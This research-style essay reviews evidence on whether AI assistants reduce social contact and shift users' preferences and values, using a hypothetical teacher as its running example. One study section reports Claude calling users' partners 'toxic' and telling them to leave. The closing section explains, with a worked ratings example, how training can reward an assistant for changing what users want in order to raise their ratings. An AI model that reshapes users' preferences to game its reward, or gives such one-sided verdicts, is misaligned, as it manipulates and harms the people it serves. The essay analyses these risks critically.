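More leisure online and less contact with other people can happen together. Suppose the teacher used to phone her sister for recipes, and only two minutes of each half-hour call were about food. Now an assistant gives her the recipe in a minute or two, and she spends the rest of the half-hour on a computer game. Her browsing records would show more leisure and almost no change in productive time, as in the household study. A survey would show that she talks to her family less, as in the experiment. The time for the game would have come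 from the phone call, which browsing records don't include.

No study has tracked the same people's screen use and conversations closely enough to show that this happens. The household study covers anyone who had ever opened ChatGPT and runs from 2022 to 2024, while the experiment covers daily users in 2026. So the people who play more games may not be the ones who see less of their friends.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

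At work, people could ask each other fewer questions and still spend about as much time together, because many questions take only a minute. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using language models for work tasks reduces people's intentions to seek help from colleagues, though people may not act as they intend. The paper also cites research by Zhai and Qu, who found that workers feel more independent and less indebted after asking an AI than after asking a colleague, which leads them to ask an AI more often later. If so, the habit could reinforce itself even if the assistant never improves.

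Surveys collected in MindLounge's *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (2026) suggest that workers commonly turn to AI instead of a colleague. In a survey by the testing company MyIQ, 74% of employees who regularly use AI said they now ask a chatbot things they would once have asked a colleague, and 48% said spontaneous conversations had become rarer. In a survey by the business directory Clutch, 45% of American workers who use AI said they take a work question to AI first, while 16% said they go to a coworker first. But 90% of the same workers said they collaborate as much as before or more.

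These answers may be compatible. A team can keep the same meetings and shared projects while its members stop asking each other how to freeze a row in a spreadsheet. MindLounge found no study that counted emails and conversations inside a company before and after it adopted AI. Microsoft's Copilot trial comes close and found no clear drop in email replies or meetings, but neither count would include a quick question asked across a desk.

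Asking someone down the corridor for help can matter beyond the answer, because it is one way to make connections that people don't usually plan and that may later help them find work. The sociologist Mark Granovetter found in 1973 that people who got a job through a personal contact had usually heard about it from someone they saw only occasionally. In 2022, researchers confirmed with experiments on more than 20 million LinkedIn users that fairly weak connections are the most useful for finding work.

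But people now ask assistants some questions that they would never have asked a colleague. In Clutch's survey, 76% said they had asked AI something about work that they were too embarrassed to ask a person. Without the assistant, they might have guessed at the answer.

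## How can a change in activities become a change in values?

Faster tools can lead programmers to code more, or a teacher to make more worksheets, without changing what they want. But people who spend more time on something may also come to care more about it. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several ways this could happen. There is decent evidence that skill affects what people enjoy, and some evidence that people can start pursuing a simple measure in place of a richer goal. The evidence that a new mix of activities changes how someone ranks their values is much weaker, because these rankings are fairly stable over years.

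### Explaining one's own behaviour

Suppose the teacher looks back on a term in which she spent 25 hours a week on materials and 15 with students. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, proposed in the 1960s, holds that people often work out their own attitudes from what they do, as an onlooker would. If so, she might conclude that materials matter a lot to her. Bem expected this only when people have no clear sense of what they think, so it should affect a new teacher more than one who has always known why she took the job.

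Knowing about the assistant should also make the teacher less likely to infer what she values from how she spends her time. If she remembers that worksheets now take half as long, she can easily explain her hours without appealing to what she cares about. Self-perception becomes more plausible once she has forgotten how long they used to take.

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance instead attributes the change to discomfort. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* gives the example of someone who strongly opposes the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner. The conflict feels unpleasant, and one way to end it is to change one's attitude. If the teacher believes that students need her time more than they need slides, she could make fewer slides, but she could also decide that students need good slides more.

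The theories make opposite predictions about what happens if someone first reminds her of her earlier view. As Greenwald (1975) explains, dissonance theory predicts a bigger attitude change, because the reminder makes her more aware of the conflict. Self-perception theory predicts a smaller one, because she no longer has to guess what she thinks.

The evidence for dissonance is weaker than it once seemed. In a classic experiment, researchers ask people to write an essay against their own opinion, and stress to some of them that they are free to refuse. Those people should change their opinion more, because they can't tell themselves they had no choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment across several laboratories and found no such difference. But people who argued against their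 own view did change their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay, according to *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024). They may have found some of their own arguments convincing. If so, the result has little bearing on the teacher, who isn't arguing for anything when she makes a worksheet about photosynthesis.

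Another classic method can make preferences seem to change when they haven't, which matters for studies of assistants too. Researchers ask people to rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one goes down, as if choosing had changed what people like. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that researchers kept using this method after Chen and Risen had shown that it can mislead. Ratings are imprecise, so someone may rate two items at 7 but like one slightly more. She will probably choose that one and rate it above the other next time, even though her liking never changed. Similarly, teachers who use an assistant mostly for materials may have preferred making materials all along.

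If the teacher is only responding to convenience, she should still rank a finished worksheet against a half-hour conversation the way she did before. Under either theory, that ranking should change. It should change less if her school sets her timetable, because she then has no choice to justify, and how she spends her hours is little evidence of what she values.

### Habit and familiarity

The teacher might also keep making worksheets because she always opens the assistant when she sits down after her last class. People can keep up such habits even when they don't like the activity. In a 2011 experiment, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they didn't like it. In a meeting room, where they had no such habit, they ate less of the stale popcorn.

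Familiarity can make people like something more. Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people rate unfamiliar words and symbols more favourably after seeing them repeatedly. But the teacher is already familiar with worksheets and conversations after years of both, so a few more hours of either probably won't do much to change how much the teacher likes them.

A change of surroundings would help to show whether the teacher spends extra hours on materials out of habit or because the assistant makes it convenient. If she moves to a new classroom with a new timetable and goes back to spending more time with her students, even though the assistant is as fast as before, the extra hours were probably a habit. If they were a response to convenience, they should continue after the move but end when she loses the assistant.

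### Skill and persistence

People tend to enjoy what they are good at, which could be because skill leads to enjoyment or because enjoyment leads to skill. *Literacy skills seem to fuel literacy enjoyment, rather than vice versa* (van Bergen, Hart and colleagues, 2023) examined which causes which, using data on 3,690 Finnish twins aged 12. Teachers rated the children's reading and writing, and the children rated their own enjoyment. Genes accounted for about 70% of the differences in skill but only 35% of those in enjoyment. Such contrasts help show the direction of causation, because whatever influences a cause should also influence its effect. The data best fit a model in which skill affected enjoyment but enjoyment did not affect skill.

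An earlier twin study, *Why do children read more?* (van Bergen, Snowling and colleagues, 2018), supports a similar conclusion about behaviour. Language Magazine reports that children's reading ability determined how much they chose to read, and that they tended to avoid reading if they found it difficult.

However, *Reading Self-Perceived Ability, Enjoyment and Achievement*, which followed 13,825 twins from age 9 or 10 to 12, found that children's motivation modestly predicted their later achievement, and vice versa. Genes largely explained these links, so it isn't clear how much more children would enjoy reading if they practised more.

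If adults are similar, the teacher should enjoy making materials more as she gets better at it, and start avoiding difficult talks with students as she falls out of practice. That would change her preferences, but she might dread these talks and still care about her students as much as before. It is also unclear which skills she is practising, because if the assistant writes the worksheets, she may be getting better at requesting and checking them and worse at writing them.

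In October 2026, Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* reported that brief AI help can reduce people's motivation. The result comes from three experiments in Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions. About half, chosen at random, had a GPT-5-based assistant in a sidebar. It already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

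These are the results on the final three problems, after exclusions:

| Task | People | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The evidence that people solved fewer problems is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more often. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed many weak participants from the comparison group, but equally weak people in the AI group could pass with the assistant's help. Overall, exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing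 everyone before they had any help, and the difference in skipping shrank to three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reading experiment did find a statistically significant difference, but it was small, with about 20 skipped questions in one group and a handful in the other.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the harm in the second experiment fell mainly on people who asked for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for people who asked for hints. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, well above the 77% in the comparison group, who hadn't used AI either. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but that test was too easy to reveal much about their persistence, since hardly anyone skipped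 a question.

The researchers propose two explanations. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect tasks to take seconds, which makes unaided work feel harder. They may also never find out what they can do by themselves. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing a useful tool. The comparison group in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but theirs contained only worked examples they had already seen.

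Practice explains at least some of the gap in solving the final problems, because the comparison group had been doing fractions by hand all along and one of those problems was identical to an earlier one.

The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use. They also measured willingness to try a task, not enjoyment or values. If the results apply to the teacher, she will give up sooner on a worksheet when the assistant is unavailable. That would make her more dependent on the assistant, but it wouldn't make her like worksheets more, and she might even go back to her students whenever the assistant is down.

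A teacher who now makes worksheets instead of talking with students may value the conversations less, or she may be out of practice. To find out which, someone could help her regain the skill. If she then goes back to talking with students while worksheets are still quick to make, she was reluctant because she was out of practice. If she still prefers a good worksheet to a good conversation, and didn't before, her preference has changed.

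### Wanting less of what is hard to get

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about such adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is available, because people adapt without intending to or noticing. He also distinguished it from learning, because an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the option returns, whereas someone who has learned that the grapes are sour will still refuse them.

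The theory applies less directly to assistants than it may seem to, because the teacher can still talk with a student. She just gives up more worksheets by doing so, since she can now make them faster. Adaptation would be more likely if her school responded to the assistant by demanding so many materials that she had no time left for students. She might then tell herself that talking with them never did much good.

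People can also come to value something more when they have less of it. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* mentions a study of people who moved from Russia to Finland and came to value security more, apparently because they felt less secure. Similarly, a teacher who rarely gets to talk with her students might come to value those conversations more.

Her opinion of conversations with students while she can't have them would distinguish the two explanations. If she is only short of time, she should rate them as highly as before and gladly accept a free afternoon with students. If her preferences have adapted, she should rate them lower and warm to them again only gradually once she has time.

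### When a measure takes over

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative's holiday with two friends who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily Fitbit goals. Nguyen argues in *Value Capture* (2024) that the friends had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions. Someone has values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. Their surroundings offer an explicit and usually simplified version of a value, such as a score. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. It isn't value capture if they use the score as a rough guide and regularly check whether it still serves what they care about. For example, someone could use a Fitbit to get healthier, notice after a few months that their knees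 hurt, and switch to swimming.

Nguyen's main evidence comes from sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the effects of a magazine's rankings of American law schools. Many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings. This was a response to incentives and needn't have involved a change in values. But Espeland and Sauder also read prospective students' online discussions, and most of these students seemed to care about the rankings themselves. It is hard to be sure from the discussions, since students might care about rankings only because employers do.

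A United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life is a cleaner example. Its publishers attached no rewards to it and warned that it was a gross oversimplification, yet governments became intensely interested in moving up. Some governments, though, may only have wanted to avoid embarrassing headlines.

The risk of value capture comes from combining an assistant's uneven help with something to count. Uneven help alone doesn't cause it, because an assistant isn't a score. If the teacher's software shows that she made 42 worksheets this month, she may start to judge her month by that number. She might still say that she cares about whether students understand photosynthesis. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because the measure changes how people apply a value without changing how they describe it. A questionnaire about general values would probably miss it.

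If the teacher makes more worksheets only because they are quick, she has no reason to feel that a month with few worksheets and several good conversations was a failure. If there were good evidence that the extra worksheets weren't helping, a teacher who uses the count as a rough guide would probably cut back, while one whose values it has captured would keep trying to beat last month's total.

### Standards shared with colleagues and friends

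Nguyen thinks groups can be captured too, such as a philosophy department that comes to focus on its student evaluation scores. Shared standards can also change without any official measure. If every teacher in a school uses an assistant, polished slides become normal and a plain handout starts to look careless. A teacher may polish her slides only to avoid comments, or she may come to see plain ones as bad work.

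People's attitudes can shift toward those of a group they join. Bardi and colleagues cite a study in which engineering students began their degree with views similar to those of social science students, but became more supportive of harsh punishment for criminals as they studied.

Values seem harder to change. Bardi and colleagues measured the values of British police trainees in their second week and again nine months later, after they had worked with experienced officers. If the job had shaped their values, the trainees should have cared more about conformity and power and less about independence by the second survey. They showed no such shift. They already differed from other Britons their age in these values when they started, which suggests that people choose jobs that suit their values. Only 39 trainees answered both times, so the study could detect a medium-sized change but not a small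 one.

Psychology and business students also had values that suited their subjects from early on. Adaptation was clearest among people who had moved from Poland to Britain, whose work, friends, language and home had all changed. This makes sense, because someone whose values don't suit their job can often pursue them elsewhere. A police officer who loves independence, for example, can find it in a hobby.

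An assistant that only speeds up worksheets changes much less of a person's life than police training does, so these results suggest that it won't change the teacher's values much. But people use assistants for nearly every kind of activity. If assistants changed people's work, friendships and leisure together, migration might be a better comparison than police training.

The teacher may have come to value polished slides, or she may polish them only because the assistant makes it easy. Moving to a school where nobody cares about slides and she has no assistant would help show which is true. If she still spends her evenings polishing them by hand, she probably values polished slides herself, although it could also be habit.

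### The case for stable values

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 from 2008 to 2020. It correlated each person's ranking of nine values at the start with their ranking at the end, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.70. It was lower among Millennials (0.51) than among Baby Boomers (0.72), and a quarter of all participants had a correlation below 0.47.

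Even these figures probably understate how stable values are. Leijen and colleagues also measured how consistently people ranked relative to others on a single value. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Steady change would have made the second figure far lower than the first, so most of the apparent change must come from imprecise measurement or short-lived fluctuation. If nobody's values really changed in the first year, the twelve-year correlation without these effects would be about 0.8.

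Young adults' values are fairly stable too. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) followed 270 people who were 20 to 28 at the start. The average correlation between their earlier and later values was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) found that changes in values in middle age were unrelated to the good and bad events people had lived through. It would be surprising if getting worksheets done faster changed people's values when those events did not.

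But values do keep changing slowly, at least up to the age of 40, according to *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), which used German surveys covering 18 and 26 years. As people got older, they cared more about other people and about security and tradition, and less about success and power. A study of assistants therefore needs a comparison group. A 30-year-old teacher who would otherwise have become less ambitious might stay the same because of her assistant, and a before-and-after comparison would show no effect.

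These surveys also mostly cover life before AI assistants, and they measure general values. They are good evidence that we shouldn't expect large changes in how people rank their values, but they provide little evidence about whether someone comes to prefer worksheets to conversations, or judges a good month by a different standard.

Changes in behaviour often don't last, either. In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested more than 50 four-week programmes to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes increased gym visits while they ran, but only 8% had a detectable effect afterwards. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks also seem to have mostly gone back to them. This suggests that a few weeks of practice don't usually create lasting preferences.

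Changes in price, including the time an activity takes, can also explain most of a change in what people do. Stigler and Becker would count even getting better at an activity as a kind of price change, so price explains much of the change that comes through skill too. An explanation based on values has to predict something that wouldn't happen just because worksheets are faster to make.

Schwartz's circle of values leads to one such prediction. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four studies in which compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell when one value became more important to people. If an assistant really makes teachers value achievement more, they should also come to value power a little more and caring for others less, including outside school. If it only helps them make worksheets faster, there is no reason to expect that pattern. Because measurements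 of one person's values are so noisy, researchers would have to look for the pattern in a large group of teachers.

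## Do people's values and preferences change after using an assistant?

After a ten-minute chat with an assistant, people gave more weight to success and status as values, but this shift had mostly disappeared by the next task. Talking to ChatGPT about personal matters for a month seems to make people more willing to discuss them with an AI and less willing to discuss them with a person. This is a change in preference, and nobody knows how long it lasts after people stop. Neither result shows a change in anyone's value hierarchy.

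### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman and colleagues studied value priorities in 200 American adults over three rounds. In each round, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice, and then filled in a 19-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. All three dilemmas set someone's own interests against what their family or partner wanted. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship hopes to work as a personal trainer, but his stepfather is pushing him to get a law degree for the sake of the family's reputation.

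Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The researchers told the assistants to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action or argue for a value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

Each person's score was the weight they gave to values with a personal focus minus the weight they gave to values with a social focus. Everyone initially gave slightly more weight to social values. Compared with the fixed-text group, scores rose by 0.43 points on a six-point scale after a chat with ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini. These increases are between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, about as large as experimenters usually achieve when they deliberately try to change people's priorities.

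Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which here means achievement and power. Each round measured it with only three questions. The average rose by a little over half a point, about what you would get if a typical participant raised one or two of those answers by one point.

Participants seem to have cared more about success without caring much less about other people. Their raw ratings of self-transcendence, which includes caring for others, changed little. The calculated scores do seem to show the trade-off that Schwartz's circle predicts between achievement and caring for others, but this is partly because the researchers measured each value relative to a person's average answer, so when one value rises, others fall automatically.

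In the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the chat groups scored almost the same as the fixed-text group, with differences of −0.06 to +0.08 points, none statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing of the gap came from the fixed-text group, whose scores were also drifting slowly towards personal focus. The chat groups hadn't fully returned to their starting scores, perhaps because giving advice on several such dilemmas itself has a small effect.

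It isn't clear whether the shift faded with time or because people had moved on to a new problem. Someone who went back to the dilemma they had discussed might still lean towards personal success. The researchers also didn't score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed anyone's advice.

### What the fixed text isolates

The fixed text was about 350 words long and combined what the same three models had written about the dilemma. It appeared on the same screen as the chats, under the same "AI assistant" label, but participants couldn't reply. Both groups therefore read AI-written text, knew it came from an AI and answered the same questions afterwards, so the difference between them must come from something about having the conversation.

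But the chats differed from the fixed text in several ways. The assistants could raise new points, while the fixed text only restated considerations already in the Reddit post. People who chatted also had to put their own thoughts into words, and they took a median of 3.7 minutes longer over the round. Someone who spent those minutes thinking alone, or talking to a friend, might have shifted just as much, but the study had no group that did either. The study also can't show how a chat compares with no AI at all, because everyone encountered AI in the second round.

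Rahman and colleagues suspect that the direction of the shift comes from the models. Earlier studies found that the values models express resemble those of rich Western populations, who put relatively more weight on autonomy and achievement. The three assistants moved people in nearly the same direction, which fits this explanation. But the experiment varied whether people chatted with an assistant, not which considerations the assistant emphasised. Another possibility is that people who discuss a stranger's problem at length start to take the stranger's side, which in these dilemmas often meant supporting someone's ambitions against their family's wishes.

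Participants' advice was closer in wording and meaning to what their own assistant had written than to another participant's chat about the same dilemma. But neither this borrowing nor how much participants liked or trusted the assistant explained whose values shifted.

Participants were also advising strangers, with nothing at stake for themselves. If the teacher asks an assistant whether to apply for a promotion that would leave her less time with students, she may have firmer views than the participants did, which could weaken the effect. But she may also talk for longer and come back to the question the next day, which could strengthen it.

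### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people prefer to share their feelings with an AI or a person. Their first three studies recruited 1,951 people. The first only asked about beliefs and choices, while the other two also included a conversation.

In two studies, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, participants chose whether to talk to an AI or a human stranger the next time they had such an experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those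 who had talked to a person.

Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But the number of people who chose each option at the start suggests that the human conversations did most of the work:

| Partner they were given | People | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62% | 46% |

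A five-minute conversation with an AI barely changed the overall share of people who chose AI, whereas one with a stranger reduced it by about 17 percentage points. The first question was about the experience people had just recalled and the second was about a future one, so we can't be sure how much of the final gap comes from each kind of conversation. But the result reflects people finding strangers better company than they expected at least as much as it reflects people coming to prefer AI after talking to it.

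Among people who asked to talk to a human, those given an AI instead were more likely to choose an AI next time than those given a human. This is the clearest evidence that unwanted contact with an AI affects later choices. The people given an AI were somewhat more satisfied with the conversation, but they didn't find the AI more empathetic or enjoyable than the others found a human stranger.

But their beliefs had changed. After the chat, they rated an AI's emotional support as highly as people who wanted an AI had rated it beforehand. By contrast, people who asked for a human and got one found that person less supportive than they had expected. These participants may have wanted a good listener all along and learned more about where to find one. Their preference between a human and an AI can change in this way without any change in their values.

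The human listeners were also a weak comparison, because they were other participants who averaged 15 words per message, while the AI averaged 57. A friend who knows the whole story might do much better. Because people made their second choice right after the chat, these two experiments can't show whether the change lasted until the next day.

### A month of daily chats

Shi and colleagues' fourth study covered 981 people over 28 days and used conversation data from OpenAI. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

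At the beginning and end of the study, participants said who they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and could tick more than one. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human, online or in person, fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

Each pair of percentages adds up to more than 100% because some participants ticked more than one answer. At least 7.5% of participants must have named both an AI and a human at the start. Someone who ticked "chatbot" for the first time at the end may therefore have added an AI to their friends without replacing anyone. But the share naming a human also fell, so some participants stopped naming a human.

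These overall changes don't show that ChatGPT caused anything, because every group used it. Over the same month, people might have warmed to AI because of something in the news, or answered differently because they had seen the questions before. Such influences should affect all three groups about equally, so the differences between topics are better evidence of an effect:

| Assigned topic | Named AI, start → end | Named a human, start → end |
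|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Among people assigned personal topics, the share naming AI rose by 12.8 percentage points more than in the non-personal group, and the share naming a human fell by 8.8 points more. People free to choose their topics also moved towards AI, but their move away from humans wasn't clearly different from the non-personal group's. Daily use alone doesn't seem to be enough to change people's preferences, since the non-personal group hardly changed.

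Worryingly, the groups in the table differed before the month began, when 31.6% of the personal group named AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, random assignment would produce a gap this large well under 1% of the time. A likely reason for the gap is that the analysis covers only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Most of the others dropped out, skipped tasks or didn't use ChatGPT enough. People who disliked the idea of confiding in a chatbot may have been especially likely to leave the personal group.

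Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers and still found the effect. The highest group also rose, although chance fluctuation would tend to bring it down. The effect is therefore probably real. But the people who stayed may have been unusually open to it, so 12.8 points may overstate the effect on everyone else.

The group that could talk about anything is the closest to ordinary use. Only about 10% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, but it shifted towards AI almost as much. Perhaps a few good conversations are enough for people to see what an AI can offer. Within all groups, people who shared more problems, or whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often, were more likely to name AI at the end. This correlation may not be causal, since people who were already warming to AI may have confided in it more.

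The study also relied on what people said they would choose, without recording whom they actually turned to, and had no follow-up after day 28. The experiment in which people gave up assistants for two weeks and saw more of others suggests that some of this behaviour can reverse, but it didn't measure which partner people preferred.

### Asking an assistant what is right

People sometimes ask an assistant for a value judgment, such as whether they were wrong to end a friendship. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts a value judgment as distorted if it doesn't fit the person's own values. Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked on the study, gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job who starts to weigh titles or pay above the creative fulfilment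 they actually care about. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study moved in a similar direction on average, though they were advising other people.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion. This potential exists when a user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, because the assistant's values could then override the user's. A smaller model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for distortion in each one as none, mild, moderate or severe.

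If the teacher asks whether she should spend less time on worksheets and the assistant asks what matters most to her, the rating is "none". If she asks once whether she was wrong to cut short a talk with a student, and the assistant firmly tells her she was, the rating would probably be "mild". It would be "severe" if she asked dozens of times whether she was a good person, or said that she trusted the assistant's moral judgment more than her own. It wouldn't normally count if the assistant agreed with a judgment she had already made or got a fact wrong.

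Severe potential for value judgment distortion appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate potential in about 1 in 210, and mild potential in about 1 in 70. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have almost 48,000 with severe potential, although the rates may differ for other assistants and users.

The count of severe cases is quite uncertain. The researchers checked their classifiers against a person's ratings of 50 conversations, covering all the patterns they measured. Claude's rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to find broad patterns, but severe cases are so rare that small errors could greatly change their count. If Claude had wrongly rated 1 in 200 of the 110,000 conversations as severe, about 550 of the roughly 710 severe cases would be mistakes. The filter also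 missed some relevant conversations, so the true number could be higher or lower.

Sharma and colleagues give rates by topic for a broader category that also includes the potential for false beliefs and for actions that don't fit a person's values. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, according to the paper's text, or 9.5%, according to a chart in Anthropic's summary. The rate was roughly 5% or 6% for society and culture and for health, and close to zero for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

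In the conversations with potential for value judgment distortion, users most often wanted Claude to judge someone in their life, their own behaviour, or whether a relationship could work. They nearly always asked for the judgment themselves and rarely argued with it. In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them.

This is worrying advice to give after hearing only one side of a story, but it doesn't show that anyone's values changed. Someone who asks a friend "Was I wrong?" also leaves a judgment to someone else, perhaps because they value the relationship and want to repair it. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's power over a patient, which makes harm possible even if the doctor doesn't misuse it.

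The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user returning to the conversation to express regret. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions that didn't fit the person's values in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgments. This last result is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method can only detect a distorted judgment if the person notices it and mentions it in the same conversation. Someone whose values have shifted will probably think their new judgment is correct. The researchers also had no confirmed example of a distorted value judgment to test their classifier on.

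Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user who asked for a verdict in December had been asking for them all year. Comparing the same people's judgments before and after months of use would be much more informative.

### How long the shifts last

The studies measured different things, and none of them followed people for long after they stopped using the assistant:

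| Study | What it measured | Result | Follow-up after the AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | More weight on personal success | One task later, when the difference had nearly vanished |
| Shi and colleagues, short chats | Preference between an AI and a stranger | People leaned towards the kind of partner they had been given | None |
| Shi and colleagues, 28 days | Preferred partners for personal matters | More people named AI after personal chats | None after day 28 |
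| Sharma and colleagues | Moral judgments handed to Claude | Severe potential in 1 in 2,100 conversations, with no change measured | None |

People in Shi and colleagues' study used ChatGPT for 28 days and took the final survey at the end of that period, so the study doesn't show how long the shift lasts. The preference might fade within a week, or it might keep growing if people go on confiding in an AI and lose the habit of calling a friend.

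Studies that tried to cause such changes give better evidence that they can last. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, people's moral judgments were still different 14 to 16 days after five-minute chats designed to change them, and the 30-minute exercise on caring for others had effects four weeks later. But both the chats and the exercise focused on a change that someone had chosen in advance. An assistant that helps with a dilemma or a worksheet gives people much less reason to reconsider what they care about.

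Even a shift that fades every time could matter if it keeps coming back. Rahman and colleagues don't know whether the effect of repeated chats would stay the same, weaken as people get used to them, or add up. Suppose the teacher consults an assistant before every difficult decision and leans slightly towards her career each time. After a few years she might be a head of department who rarely sees a student, even if she still ranks her values as she did at the start, so her career would be poor evidence of what she values.

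To find out whether using an assistant changes how people rank their values, researchers would have to measure many users' values repeatedly over months or years. A limited search found no study that has done this.

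## Can training reward an assistant for changing its users?

Training can reward an assistant for changing its users even if nobody intends it to. If developers reward an assistant for high ratings, it can earn them by giving people what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. The change still counts as unintended because no person chose it, but the training pushes towards it. Researchers have produced this effect in simulations. Companies train and select assistants partly on users' reactions, but their published tests don't show whether anyone's preferences changed as a result.

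### Three sessions with the teacher

Suppose that in each session an assistant can either help the teacher think through a lesson or give her a ready-made worksheet. At first, she rates help with thinking 6 out of 10 and a worksheet 5. After she gets one worksheet, she rates every later one 9, while her rating of help with thinking stays at 6.

| Plan | Ratings she gives | Total | Total by her original ratings |
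|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheets throughout | 5 + 9 + 9 | 23 | 15 |
| Help with thinking once, then worksheets | 6 + 5 + 9 | 20 | 16 |
| Help with thinking throughout | 6 + 6 + 6 | 18 | 18 |

A system rewarded for the total will learn to give worksheets from the start, although that is the worst of the three plans by her original ratings. It can learn this without any concept of a preference, because training makes whatever came before a high total more likely, and she gives 9s only after a worksheet. The system loses one point on the first worksheet and gains three on each later one, so changing her preferences raises the total as soon as there is a second session.

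A system rewarded only for the next rating helps her think, because that earns a 6 and a worksheet would earn a 5. It makes the same choice each time, so she never gets the worksheet that would change her ratings. This protection is fragile, because if she asks for a worksheet even once, her rating jumps to 9 and the system will favour worksheets from then on.

Choosing between model versions can also undo the protection. Suppose a developer trains two versions, rewarding each only for the next rating, and one hands out worksheets more readily. The developer tries each on a different group of teachers for three sessions and keeps the one with the higher average rating. The worksheet version wins by 7.7 to 6. The developer would have picked the other version after a one-session test with new teachers, but not with teachers who had already used worksheets, because they would rate a worksheet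 at 9 straight away.

The jump from 5 to 9 could be good or bad. The teacher may have discovered that worksheets help her students, or she may have lost patience with thinking about lessons. Her ratings are the same in both cases, and both could happen without a change in her values.

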